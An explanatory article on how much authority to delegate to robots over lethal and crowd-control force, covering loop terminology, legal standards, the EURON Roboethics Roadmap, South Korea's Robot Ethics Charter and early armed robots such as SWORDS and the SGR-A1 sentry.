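# How much authority to delegate to robots: human control over lethal and crowd-control force

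## The question roboticists asked in 2006 and the terms it needs

Delegating authority to a robot means letting it make a decision without asking a person at that moment. Here, the decision is whether to use force on people, such as by shooting an enemy soldier or driving back a crowd with tear gas. Engineers, soldiers, lawyers and diplomats have argued since the mid-2000s about how much of this authority, if any, a robot should have.

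An early public version of the question appeared in Britain's *Sunday Times* in June 2006. Habershon and Woods (2006), in *No sex please, robot, just clean the floor*, reported that an international group of scientists would soon publish a "code of ethics" for machines. Its chief architect was Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist in Genoa, where the European Robotics Research Network (EURON) had recently held a meeting on the subject. The group's key areas included ensuring human control of robots, preventing illegal use, protecting the data that robots acquire, and making each machine identifiable and traceable. Human control comes first in that list, though the article does not say that the group ranked the areas. The item seemed to have little to do with weapons. In EURON's *Roboethics Roadmap* (2006), which followed in July, the matching recommendation is a safety measure for commercial robots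 that would let operators limit a robot's autonomy when they cannot guarantee that it will behave correctly.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, brought up force. "The question is what authority are we going to delegate to these machines?" he told the newspaper, giving as examples "lethal force, or any force, like crowd control". He did not answer the question there. Soon afterwards, Arkin and Moshkina wrote in *Lethality and Autonomous Robots* that they had deliberately avoided a formal position on whether such weapons were appropriate, although they were already studying the idea that robots might behave more humanely in war than people do. Arkin later accepted that idea, as he wrote in *On the Ethical Quandaries of a Practicing Roboticist*, but it would be a mistake to read this later view into his remarks to the newspaper.

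### Several questions in one

Arkin's remark runs together a number of questions that a person could answer in different ways.

Whether a robot may use force is a separate question from whether it may decide to. Suppose police officers mount a shotgun on a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, and one of them aims through its camera and fires. The robot delivered the force, but the officer made the decision, so nobody has delegated it. One could still object, for example because distance from the target might make officers quicker to shoot, but that objection isn't about machine judgment. Arkin's wording in the newspaper blurs the difference, since he asked about authority and then moved straight to giving robots the "ability" to use lethal force. In *From the Battlefield to the Bedroom*, an article for his university, Georgia Tech, he asked more exactly, "can a robot pull the trigger on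 its own?"

"Any force" includes electric shock, tear gas and rubber projectiles, which are meant to stop or move people without killing them but sometimes kill them anyway. These may not be easier to delegate in practice than lethal force. A mistake with them usually does less harm, but the people in charge will probably allow them to be used more often and against more people.

The target matters at least as much as the weapon, so someone can accept a gun that fires on missiles by itself without accepting a robot that picks out people. The Phalanx, which the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980, is a gun that finds, tracks and fires on incoming missiles by itself. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but says that defensive systems of this type seem less dangerous to civilians because they shoot at munitions and do not go out to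 attack anyone. The organisation still worried about falling shrapnel in populated areas.

Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. *Trust Me, I'm A Robot* (2006), an article in The Economist, reports that roboticists were already asking whether "system malfunction" would be a justifiable defence for a robotic fighter plane that mistakenly fired on civilians. Human Rights Watch later considered whether to blame the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself, and found none of these options satisfactory. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin held that a human must always bear the responsibility in the end because the machine is not a moral agent, but this does not settle which human.

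### Robot, autonomy and delegation

Arkin and Moshkina defined a robot as an automated machine or vehicle "capable of independent perception, reasoning and action". Human Rights Watch used a slightly broader definition, a machine that can sense and act according to its programming, and explicitly included remote-controlled drones. The broader definition is more useful here because it includes machines over which people retain full authority.

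"Autonomy" is a more confusing term because philosophers and roboticists use it differently. Philosophers usually mean that an agent has free will and can bear moral responsibility, while roboticists mean much less. For Arkin, a weapon is autonomous if it can designate and engage a target (that is, choose and attack it) without additional human intervention, once a person has given it the task. In a chapter for a collection from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA 2017), he described autonomy as the delegation of decision-making to a machine that a human has programmed beforehand. Autonomy in this sense doesn't imply that the robot wants anything or understands what it is doing.

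An autonomous machine also differs from an automatic one. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor quoted by Human Rights Watch, distinguished the two by where they work. An arm that paints cars is automatic because it repeats a fixed sequence in surroundings arranged for it. An autonomous robot also runs a program, but it works in open, unstructured surroundings and adjusts its movements to what its sensors pick up, so its programmers cannot list every situation in advance. If the machine also learns, Habershon and Woods reported, it may become impossible to predict exactly how it will behave. Anyone who delegates a decision to such a machine is therefore approving its choices before anyone has seen them.

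Arkin and Moshkina turned these ideas into two categories for their survey of opinion on military robots. A robot acting as an extension of the soldier is under a person's direct authority, "including authority over the use of lethal force". An autonomous robot needs no direct human involvement beyond being assigned a high-level mission. It makes its own decisions within that mission, and may decide to kill.

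The physical machine can be the same in both cases. South Korea installed a sentry robot, the SGR-1, along its border with the North for testing in 2010. It detects people with heat and motion sensors and carries a machine gun and a grenade launcher. Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 that the sentry could not fire without a human command, but also that an engineering journal had described an automatic mode in which the robot can make the decision. Switching to that mode would transfer the decision to fire from a human to the robot without changing the gun or sensors, and "delegation" refers to this transfer.

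### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on armed robots usually classify them by what the human does in the "loop", the steps from finding a target to firing at it.

With a person in the loop, the robot cannot use force until someone commands it to. The Predator and Reaper drones that the United States flew over Afghanistan worked this way. The aircraft carried cameras and missiles, and a person, often on the other side of the world, made the final decision to fire.

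With a person on the loop, the robot selects targets and fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it. An example is the C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx that the United States deployed at bases in Iraq from 2005 to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quoted, said its operator had only a veto during operation and about half a second to use it.

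When people are out of the loop, the robot selects and attacks targets without anyone approving or supervising the attack. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats it as arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's own definition. That would mean such weapons already exist, though they are commonly assumed to belong to the future. The Harpy's targets are transmitters, however, and a radar signal is much easier for a machine to recognise than a combatant.

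Sources apply these categories differently. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a person on the loop, if the supervision was too limited to make a real difference. Arkin, by contrast, argued in his chapter for UNODA that because a commander has to define the robot's mission, "a human is still in the loop, so to speak" at the highest level. On that reading nearly every weapon has a human in the loop, and readers can no longer tell from the phrase whether a person approved a particular shot. Arkin also noted that an advisory board to the US Department of Defense had recommended in 2012 that the department give up the debate over levels of autonomy.

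The US Department of Defense kept its definitions in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its directive on autonomy in weapons, and they are stricter than the loop terms about where delegation begins. They classify a weapon by who selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. So a missile that steers itself on to a tank after launch is semi-autonomous if a person picked out that tank or the particular formation it belongs to. Naming a model of tank and letting the weapon look for examples does not count as selecting a target, because the weapon then chooses which tanks to attack.

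Diplomats in Geneva have settled on similar wording in their drafts, but not yet in a treaty. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) quotes the draft text for the United Nations talks in August 2026, which describes a weapon whose components can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in.

Hardware alone does not determine which of these definitions applies to a weapon. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still made the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the operator in the loop. A military could remove this step by changing its orders.

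### Two legal standards for force

Arkin mentioned lethal force and crowd control in one breath, but different law usually governs them.

The laws of war, which apply in armed conflict, allow a soldier to kill enemy combatants. The soldier need not wait for a threat or, on the usual interpretation, try to capture the enemy first. Even sleeping or retreating combatants are lawful targets, but those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are not. Two rules provide most of the protection for everyone else. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects, and never at civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain, and the lives of the targeted combatants do not count as part of that harm.

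Arkin adds military necessity and a ban on unnecessary suffering, and holds that under existing law nobody may develop or use an autonomous weapon until it can demonstrably meet these tests. Human Rights Watch applied much the same tests and concluded that no such weapon could ever pass. They disagree far more about what machines can do than about what the law requires.

Policing comes under human rights law, which starts from each person's right to life. The standard is usually taken from the United Nations' 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials. Officers must try non-violent means first as far as possible, and any force they use must be necessary and in proportion to the seriousness of the threat. They may fire on someone only in grave cases, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when milder means would not be enough.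 They may shoot to kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. "Proportionality" thus means something different in policing, because officers must also weigh the harm to the person they are trying to stop. There is also no class of people, equivalent to enemy combatants, whom an officer may kill because of their status.

A sentry robot might detect a man with a rifle half a mile away at night. He is walking away and has not noticed the robot, and nobody else is near. If the robot shoots him dead during a war and he is an enemy soldier, the shot is lawful because he is a combatant and it puts no civilian at risk. It makes no difference that his back was turned. If the robot is guarding a border in peacetime and the man is a smuggler, the same shot is an unlawful killing because he was not threatening anyone's life, and the guards could have called out to him, followed him or let him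 go.

The robot's sensors might have recorded almost the same scene both times. A camera could not detect much of what separates the two cases, above all whether a war is going on. Engineers therefore cannot make a police robot by turning down the settings on a military one. Software for war has to establish who somebody is, while software for policing has to judge what a person is about to do and whether anything short of shooting would prevent it.

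Rules on crowd control can also be stricter for armies than for police. Police may use tear gas to disperse a riot when necessary, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The rules for a robot also depend on what it is doing, not just on whether it belongs to an army or a police force. Soldiers who occupy a town and face a crowd of unarmed protesters are doing police work, and the stricter police rules on killing apply to them while they do it. A robot at a checkpoint in that town could face an armed attack and a demonstration on the same day, and somebody would have to decide which rules it should follow in each case, or delegate that decision to the robot too.

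## 2004 to 2007: roboticists and governments weigh forms of regulation

The list of concerns that the *Sunday Times* printed in June 2006 came out of about two years of meetings. Gianmarco Veruggio had coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, and in January 2004 his School of Robotics held the first international symposium on the subject in Sanremo, Italy. Philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists attended as well as engineers. *The Birth of Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2005) reports that the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui noticed three attitudes among the roboticists. Some considered their work strictly technical and saw no moral responsibility in it. Others asked whether robots would do good or harm by the standards of their own society, for instance in caring for elderly people. A few worried about long-term effects such as a wider gap between rich and poor countries. This split matters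 for regulation because a voluntary code would probably attract the second and third groups but not the first.

A month later, participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed a World Robot Declaration. It has three main statements: the next generation of robots will be partners that coexist with people, will assist them physically and psychologically, and will contribute to "a safe and peaceful society". These are predictions, so they did not commit the signatories to anything. The signatories also called for technical standards and for public bodies to start using robots, mainly so that the public would accept them. They did not mention weapons. A government that put armed robots on its border could even have claimed to be acting in the spirit of the declaration, on the grounds that the robots kept society safe.

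Also in 2004, the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, a worldwide association of engineers, set up a three-member technical committee on roboethics that included Ronald Arkin. At the committee's workshop in Barcelona in April 2005, Veruggio included war among the subjects the new field should study. He warned that war would become far less costly if those who wage it no longer had to worry about human life, and he listed responsibility for what robots do, or fail to do, as a problem for lawyers.

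EURON, the European research network, then paid for a longer workshop in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. Arkin recalled in his article for Georgia Tech that this series of meetings had included representatives of the Vatican and Pugwash, an organisation scientists founded to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. The Genoa workshop produced the *Roboethics Roadmap*, which had more than 50 contributors and reached release 1.1 in July. Arkin called it "some evidence of progress".

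### Ten forms that a rule could take

A rule about robots could be anything from a personal promise to a criminal law. *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) lists ten forms, with definitions taken from a European Commission text by Kathinka Evers on codes of conduct in research. The list usually includes an example of each form but often omits who would be bound.

| Form | Who is bound | How strongly | Example in the Roadmap |
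|---|---|---|---|
| Oath or pledge | The person who takes it | By conscience | A pledge for young scientists that thousands of students had signed |
| Code or guideline | Members of the profession or institution that adopts it | Anything from advice to disciplinary rules | A code of research ethics |
| Appeal | Nobody | It only asks for support | An appeal to German chemists to endorse a resolution against racism |
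| Recommendation | Nobody | It gives advice, sometimes forcefully | Council of Europe advice to governments on university research |
| Manifesto | Nobody, though signatories stake their reputations | It announces aims or opinions | The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 against nuclear war |
| Statement or declaration | Members of the body that issues it, or states that accept it | Weakly or strongly, morally or legally | United Nations declarations |
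| Resolution | The organisation that votes for it | It depends on the organisation's own rules | None |
| Convention | States that ratify it | By international law | The 1997 European convention on human rights and biomedicine |
| Charter | The body that it establishes | By law, in principle with sanctions | The Charter of the United Nations |
| Law | Everyone under the government that makes it | Courts enforce it | None |

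The Roadmap treats a United Nations declaration as binding on countries that have accepted it, though it notes that lawyers dispute this. It also describes "charter" as an ambiguous term, so a document called a charter may or may not have legal force.

The form of regulation makes a large practical difference. An engineer who swore an oath to follow the rule "no robot may use force without human approval" would have to refuse to build a sentry robot with an automatic firing mode. But the oath would not bind the soldiers who use the sentry, and the defence ministry could hire a different engineer. Even a sincere engineer might find the oath hard to keep, because software written to steer a delivery robot can end up steering an armed one.

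If the IEEE put the rule into a professional code, it could expel members who broke it. The code would reach more people and give engineers something to cite when an employer pressured them. But it would have little effect on someone who works for an army and doesn't need to belong to the IEEE. A declaration by an international conference could embarrass a government that ignored it, but would not be legally binding.

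A national law would apply to the people who give the robot its orders. If it covered the police, a court could convict a police chief who switched a robot to automatic fire. But a national law doesn't bind the other side in a war. A government that expects its enemies to use faster, automatic weapons has a reason to exempt its own army or not pass the law.

A convention partly addresses this worry because states accept the same duty together. But it binds only the states that ratify it, and the states that most want such weapons are the most likely to stay out. A state that joins would also need its own laws or military orders to make individual soldiers comply.

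The rule is harder to word in a more binding form, because an oath can leave "force" and "approval" vague but a court has to know what they mean. Read literally, the rule would stop the Phalanx gun from shooting down a missile until a person had approved the shot, and there might be no time for that. Drafters could limit the rule to force against people, or they could count switching the gun on as approval. But the second option would also let a commander approve in the morning a whole day of shooting by a sentry robot.

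The Roadmap does not say which of the ten forms would suit robots, but it warns that no rule will work without at least some supporting conditions, such as transparent procedures, periodic review, ethics committees and public debate. Armies would struggle to make their procedures transparent because they usually keep the details of their weapons secret.

### What the Roadmap says about armed robots

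The section on military robotics fills about one page out of 42. It covers "intelligent weapons" (such as autonomous tanks, missiles and pilotless bombers) and soldiers whose strength or senses are enhanced by robotic equipment. It also covers "robot soldiers", humanoid machines that would replace people one for one in city fighting, indoor security, patrols and surveillance. The section lists as one attraction of the human shape that an army would not have to change its "engagement rules". This assumes a robot could follow rules written for people, and much of the later debate was about whether it could.

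The Roadmap lists four benefits:

- superior strength in tactics and operations
- "Unemotional behaviour, potentially more ethical than humans"
- fewer deaths in the army that uses the robots
- better performance by the enhanced soldiers than by ordinary ones

It lists six problems:

- robots cannot manage the "unstructured complexity" of a hostile scene
- machine learning makes their behaviour unpredictable
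- it is unclear who is liable for their misbehaviour or crimes
- people who serve in mixed teams with robots may suffer psychologically
- telling humans from robots may be difficult, both in practice and psychologically
- enhanced soldiers may become overstressed and dehumanised

The Roadmap gives no evidence or argument for its remark about more ethical behaviour, though Arkin later made a detailed case for the idea. The remark is also hard to reconcile with the first two problems, because a robot that never panics or takes revenge will still kill the wrong people if it cannot make sense of a crowded street. The third benefit concerns deaths on only one side. Elsewhere, the contributors did worry about using military robots against populations without such technology, and thought the subject deserved its own investigation.

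The Roadmap recommends promoting public debate on the problems facing democracies. It also recommends encouraging critical thinking among roboticists in military research programmes, so that they watch more closely for threats to humankind. Its third recommendation, to create working groups inside existing organisations "for compliance with international regulations", comes closest to law but concerns obedience to existing rules. The Roadmap proposes no new law on force and no requirement that a person approve its use.

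The recommendation on limiting a robot's autonomy comes in the chapter on humanoid robots and covers only commercial products. The contributors also asked for locks against illegal use, a recorder like an aircraft's black box, a serial number for every robot, and encryption for the data it collects. The *Sunday Times* had printed almost the same list. Even for these products, the contributors proposed only that standards committees study whether international rules were possible. None of these measures appears in the military section, though a black box would be at least as useful after a shooting as after a kitchen accident.

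The newspaper had also promised a "code of ethics". Veruggio wrote in the Roadmap, which was not binding, that the document could not be a declaration of principles because the Genoa workshop was not an official committee with the right to draw one up. Veruggio and Operto (2006), in *Roboethics*, repeated the point that December. Both were central to the project, and Fiorella Operto was a co-organiser of the Sanremo symposium. The organisers had picked the participants for their earlier work on such questions, openness to other cultures and interest in applied ethics, but nobody had given them a mandate to make rules for their profession, let alone for armies. Their final recommendations were therefore modest. They wanted the European Group on Ethics to take up the subject, and they called for a roboethics community along the lines of bioethics committees, an interest group inside EURON and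 more public discussion.

### Ethics for people, and the use of precaution

The contributors chose to write ethics for the people who design, make and use robots, rather than moral rules for robots to follow. They knew of papers arguing that robots might one day be moral beings, but they considered only what seemed foreseeable within ten years and thought it premature to discuss machine consciousness or free will. They also argued that nobody could sensibly build artificial ethics into a robot's control system until roboethics had become established in society.

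If ethics belongs to people, a robot that shoots a civilian has not behaved unethically, and investigators have to look at whoever built it, bought it or sent it out. That makes it harder to blame the machine, but leaves open how to divide the blame among those people. It also leaves open when the robot should fire. Once a commander has delegated that decision, the robot's software has to contain some test for making it, and somebody has to write that test. Arkin took up that engineering problem soon afterwards.

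In *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, an interview from a few years later, Veruggio and Operto defended the original choice. Veruggio said that roboethics was not an "ethical chip" in the hardware. He complained that people confuse themselves by using words such as "intelligence" and "autonomy" for both humans and machines, and suggested adding a star when the words refer to robots, as in "intelligence*".

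The Roadmap also advises professionals to follow the precautionary principle. Under the 1998 version it cites, people should take precautions against a threat to human health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The Roadmap introduces the principle by remarking that people already delegate crucial parts of their safety and health to machines.

Applied to armed robots, the precautionary principle would seem to put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to delegate the decision to fire. Until they could show that a robot reliably tells fighters from civilians, a person would have to approve each shot. The Roadmap does not draw this conclusion. The rules it derives from the principle concern matters such as informed consent, discrimination and data protection, and it endorses the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini's warning that precaution should not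 paralyse science.

The principle would not settle the matter anyway, because it sets no standard for how much precaution is enough. People could cite it to support either a supervisor with a veto or a ban. And if robots killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, keeping them out of war would also lead to civilian deaths, which the principle as the Roadmap states it gives no way to weigh.

By the time of the interview, Veruggio had become much firmer about weapons and had moved to one of the strongest of the ten forms of regulation in the Roadmap. He argued that in a civilised society only humans may decide the fate of other humans. Giving robots a "license to kill", he said, was too grave a step for any nation to take alone, and he wanted a chapter on robots added to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

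In the same interview Veruggio cited ETHICBOTS, a parallel European project whose work the Genoa participants had heard about. Its researchers rejected a general rule that a human must approve every robot action in advance. They recommended ranking people above robots in the chain of control as far as costs and risks allow, and systematically reviewing the ethics of any robot that may override or bypass people. This is compatible with Veruggio's view if killing is a special case, so that a robot may brake or change course by itself but may not decide to shoot someone. It is less clear what either position implies for a robot with tear gas, which normally does not kill.

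### South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter

Veruggio thought the governments of Japan and South Korea handled these questions more pragmatically than those of Europe or America. In his view, their societies trusted technology more, and official committees there had already begun to draft guidelines, which might encourage Western experts to propose firmer rules of their own.

The best-known attempt came from South Korea, where the Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced in March 2007 that it would complete a Robot Ethics Charter that year. The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots* suggested that it might be the first government-backed ethical code for robots. The stated priorities were the same four that the *Sunday Times* had reported from the Genoa group the year before, in the same order, with human control of robots first. The Korean drafters, or the journalists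 who wrote about them, had probably read about the Roadmap.

Kim Dae-won, a professor at Myongji University, led the drafting of the charter. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn described the team as 12 scientists, doctors, psychologists and robot developers, and quoted Kim as saying they were setting rules on "how far robotic technology can go". Nobody reported any lawyers, police officers or soldiers among them. Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007) reported that the charter would protect robots from abuse as well as humans from harm, and that the government planned to print it in primary-school textbooks. TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007) added that it would set ethical standards for rebuilding and destroying robots.

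The charter did not cover the use of force. Kim said that military robots would need separate rules, because legal liability might create a hurdle for manufacturers. Yet South Korea had unveiled its armed sentry robot only the year before. So, as in the Roadmap, "human control" headed the list of priorities but did not apply to armed robots. A manager at the Korean robot manufacturers' association did not oppose a charter, but he said that the industry needed practical guidelines more than a broad, nonbinding declaration.

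### Asimov's laws as a model

Several reports said that the charter would probably follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov set out in a 1942 story. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the other two. In *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a conference paper about the Genoa project, Veruggio had asked whether these laws could become the ethics of robots, and left the question open.

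As regulation, Asimov's laws of robotics would be stricter than a rule requiring human approval for force. They rank obedience below the ban on injuring humans, so a robot would have to refuse an order to shoot someone even if a general gave it and the target was lawful. A country that adopted the laws would have to give up all armed robots, including remote-controlled ones if they counted as robots.

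Asimov's laws also fail in ordinary police work. Suppose a gunman is about to fire into a crowd and the only way to stop him is to hurt him. A robot would break the first law either by hurting him or by doing nothing. Under human law, the test is whether force is necessary and proportionate to the threat. Asimov's laws have no equivalent test. A programmer would also have to turn "harm" into something a machine can detect.

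Ian Kerr, who held a research chair in ethics, law and technology at the University of Ottawa, raised the conflict between the charter and South Korea's own weapons. In *Minding The Machines*, an article for the *Ottawa Citizen*, Kerr (2007) asked whether Samsung's sentry robot could satisfy both of Asimov's first two laws "without abandoning its fundamental purpose", and what the charter would say about such machines. The ministry had promised guidelines for makers, users and "the robots themselves". Kerr thought the last part was confused because he agreed with the Roadmap that Asimov's laws constrain the people who build robots, not the robots themselves.

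Kerr's larger criticism was that the charter had little to do with ethics. He saw an economic motive, since the government wanted to create a world market for household robots, and a social one, since South Korea had the world's lowest birthrate and expected to run short of workers and carers. He feared that talk of laws for robots would distract people from asking whether robots should take over these roles. The Journal of Korean Electronics' *Robot Ethics Charter Due* (2007) supports the economic part of his argument, presenting the charter alongside the government's aim of making the country's robot industry one of the world's top three by 2013. Safety rules with a commercial motive can still be useful, but the motive may help to explain why the drafters concentrated on household products.

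### What became of the charter in law

Reuters expected the charter to appear online in early June 2007, while other reports gave the end of the year. In March 2008 South Korea passed the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act*, but its main purpose was to promote the industry. Under Article 18 the government "may enact and promulgate" a charter on robot ethics, but does not have to. In 2011 a Korean security specialist was still calling for the charter to be enacted.

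The legislators also changed whom the charter was for. *Robots face the law in South Korea* (2007), published in the trade journal *Industrial Robot*, had reported that the new rules were "not for its citizens but for the robot population". Article 2 of the Act defines the charter as a code of conduct for the people who develop, manufacture and use intelligent robots. The Genoa group and Kerr had taken the same position, which makes legal sense because courts cannot fine robots.

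The Act requires the government to prepare measures to spread the charter and to address putting it into practice in its five-year plans for the industry. But Article 18 sets no penalty for a manufacturer or user who ignores the charter. The article was still in the version of the Act that the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025) listed as promulgated in October 2025. The Act's implementing decree, as listed by the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2024), has articles on the charter's content and on a robot ethics advisory committee. After 17 years, the charter still did not clearly bind anyone who builds or uses a robot.

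Of the texts that roboticists and officials discussed between 2004 and 2007, only the Korean charter led to a statute, the Intelligent Robot Development and Promotion Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Intelligent Robot Development and Promotion Act* records an amendment, in force since November 2023, that sets operating conditions for outdoor robots in work such as delivery and surveillance. The Act now has articles on certifying these robots' safety, withdrawing certificates, and requiring insurance. The parts that bind robot operators resemble the rules for cars, and none of the Act's article headings mentions weapons or the use of force.

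## 2005 to 2008: the first armed ground robots and proposals to limit what they may decide

While roboticists and officials drafted texts that left weapons out, American soldiers were putting weapons on robots. The first ground robot used to wound or kill someone was the MARCbot, a cheap four-wheeled machine that looks like a toy truck with a camera on a stalk and was normally used to look for bombs under cars. Sharkey recounts in *Killing Made Easy* that one American unit loaded its MARCbots with Claymore anti-personnel mines and sent them into alleys where insurgents might be waiting in ambush. When the soldiers found someone, they set off the mine. The army had not approved this use, but the soldiers delegated nothing to the robot, because they chose when to detonate the mine.

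The US Army's official armed robot was SWORDS, a small tracked vehicle built by the Massachusetts company Foster-Miller. In January 2005 the army was preparing to send 18 of them to Iraq within a few months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army’s Latest Recruits for Iraq*. The army sent three in June 2007. Foster-Miller's data sheet, *Weaponized Talon*, lists an M16 rifle, two kinds of machine gun and a .50-calibre rifle among the weapons the robot could carry. Magnuson recalls in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that its obvious use was to go round corners and into buildings ahead of the troops.

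The SWORDS robot had very little intelligence of its own, as Singer (2009) explains in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*. A soldier controlled it by radio or fibre-optic cable and fired its weapon. Five cameras gave the operator a better view than a rifleman has. One soldier told Singer that he could read name tags at 300 to 400 metres and see whether a man's rifle was set to fire.

Accounts differ on whether SWORDS ever fought. Singer wrote that it had done street patrols, sniping and checkpoint duty, while Sharkey concluded that, as far as anyone could tell, it never went into action. Kevin Fahey, the army official responsible for ground systems, said that the gun had started to move when it should not have. Gizmodo reported that Foster-Miller dismissed the resulting story that the robots had been withdrawn as "an urban legend" and said they were still in the field. Fahey's remark points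 to a risk that rules about delegation cannot remove, because a faulty gun can move without anyone having decided to fire it.

The dispute over South Korea's border sentry robot, the SGR-A1, was about whether it was designed to be able to fire on its own. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) reports that the robot can spot a person two miles away by day and one mile at night, call out a warning, and recognise someone who drops a weapon and raises both hands. Its machine gun has a range of 800 metres. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Navy, says that either a soldier or the robot itself could fire the gun, but gives no source. A spokesman for Samsung, the manufacturer, said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire" at what they detect, and the company had earlier told a magazine that a person had to turn a key before pressing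 the fire button.

Velez-Green leaned towards believing that the automatic mode existed, but admitted he could not be sure. He relied partly on a 2007 remark by the head of Samsung's design team that a human "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting, which he took to imply that the robot could. This is weak evidence, since an engineer might say the same about a robot with no such mode. His better point was that South Korea had already had bad publicity over "killer robots", so neither the company nor the government could easily have admitted to an automatic mode.

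### What US officials thought the law allowed

The Pentagon requires lawyers to review every new weapon before the armed forces acquire it. John Canning, an engineer at the US Navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, wrote in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* that the lawyers ask whether the weapon causes needless suffering, whether its users can direct it at lawful targets only, and whether any treaty or American law specifically prohibits it. None of these questions is about whether a person or a machine decides to fire. Canning thought the second question, about telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, was the critical one for autonomous robots.

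He discussed the matter with lawyers from the Navy and from the Defense Department's general counsel. He and his co-author reported in Dabringer's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that the lawyers thought a robot that targeted people by itself would be unlikely to pass the review. Insurgents and civilians dressed alike, and soldiers already struggled to tell them apart. The Navy's lawyers intended to require a person in the loop for any robot designed to target people, but they thought autonomous fire against weapons might be possible.

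This forecast of how a review would go is second-hand, and it comes from an engineer whose own proposal it supports. It also depends on the state of the technology, because robots that became good at recognising combatants might pass a review based on the same three questions.

Sharkey quotes Colonel Lee Fetterman, who worked on requirements for the army's future combat vehicles, as saying, "Men should decide to kill other men, not machines." Better sensors could not meet this objection. Fetterman called it a moral imperative for people to make the decision, but he did not claim that the law required it.

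Lin and his co-authors wrote that the laws of war and rules of engagement generally require human "eyes on target", in person or through a camera. But they suggested that target-recognition software might substitute for human eyes if engineers had tested it well enough.

### A person approves every shot

Suppose two countries are at war and a sentry robot with a machine gun guards a strip of land along the border. At two in the morning it detects a man 500 metres away, walking towards it with a long gun. He may be an enemy soldier, a deserter who wants to surrender, or a farmer hunting wild boar with a shotgun. Under the laws of war, the defenders may kill the soldier, but not the farmer, nor the deserter once he has clearly surrendered. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions adds that a person must be considered a civilian if there is doubt.

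The simplest limit is to require a person to approve every shot. The sentry would sound an alarm and show its pictures to an operator, who could call out to the person it has detected, send a patrol, or wait to see what the person does. The operator might remember that a farmer crosses that field most nights. But the rule guarantees only that a person chooses to fire, and at night the operator may have to choose from a blurred thermal image with a line across it.

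Canning's main complaint was that each armed robot needed an operator "welded" to it, which he called a "performance- and cost-killer" for an army that wanted large numbers. Velez-Green raised a tactical problem: if attackers crossed the 250-kilometre Korean border at several points at once, a few operators could not follow them all. Some attackers would get through, or the operators would start approving shots without looking properly, and then the farmer would be little safer than with an automatic gun. The rule also fails if the enemy jams the link, because the robot then cannot fire at anyone.

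### Machines target machines

Canning wanted to free the operators without letting robots target people on their own. His rule was "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". In his terms, an autonomous robot could attack the bow or the arrow but not the archer, meaning the weapon but not the person using it. If commanders needed to kill a particular person, an operator would take over by remote control.

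In practice the robot would search for weapons, warn an enemy that it was about to destroy his weapon, and give him time to put it down. It might use a non-lethal device, such as a beam that painfully heats the skin, to drive him away from the weapon before shooting at it. The robot would also record its sensor data, so that if the enemy tricked it into killing the wrong person, the army could show how it happened. Canning's "dream machine" would walk up to a soldier, take his rifle, saw it in half, hand back the pieces and tell him to have a nice day.

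He argued that the US military already followed this rule. Besides the Phalanx, he cited the Patriot system, which can also fire on missiles automatically, and the CAPTOR mine, which was in service from 1979 to 2000 and listened for submarines but ignored surface ships. These precedents don't carry over well to rifles. The Pentagon's 2007 roadmap for unmanned systems, which Campa (2019) quotes in *De Bello Robotico*, did not class mines and cruise missiles as unmanned vehicles. More importantly, a submarine is large, has a distinctive sound and is not something civilians own, whereas a rifle is small, is held by a person and may belong to a farmer.

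At the border, the sentry would order the man to drop his gun. The deserter would probably be glad to, and the soldier might drop it, run or shoot. The farmer may not understand the language and may keep walking with his shotgun. The sentry has only a machine gun, so it can't hit the shotgun without hitting the farmer. Canning accepted that people might die as a "secondary consequence" of attacks on weapons, and wrote that an enemy could choose between abandoning his weapon and dying. But the farmer isn't an enemy, and if he doesn't understand the order, he may not know he has that choice.

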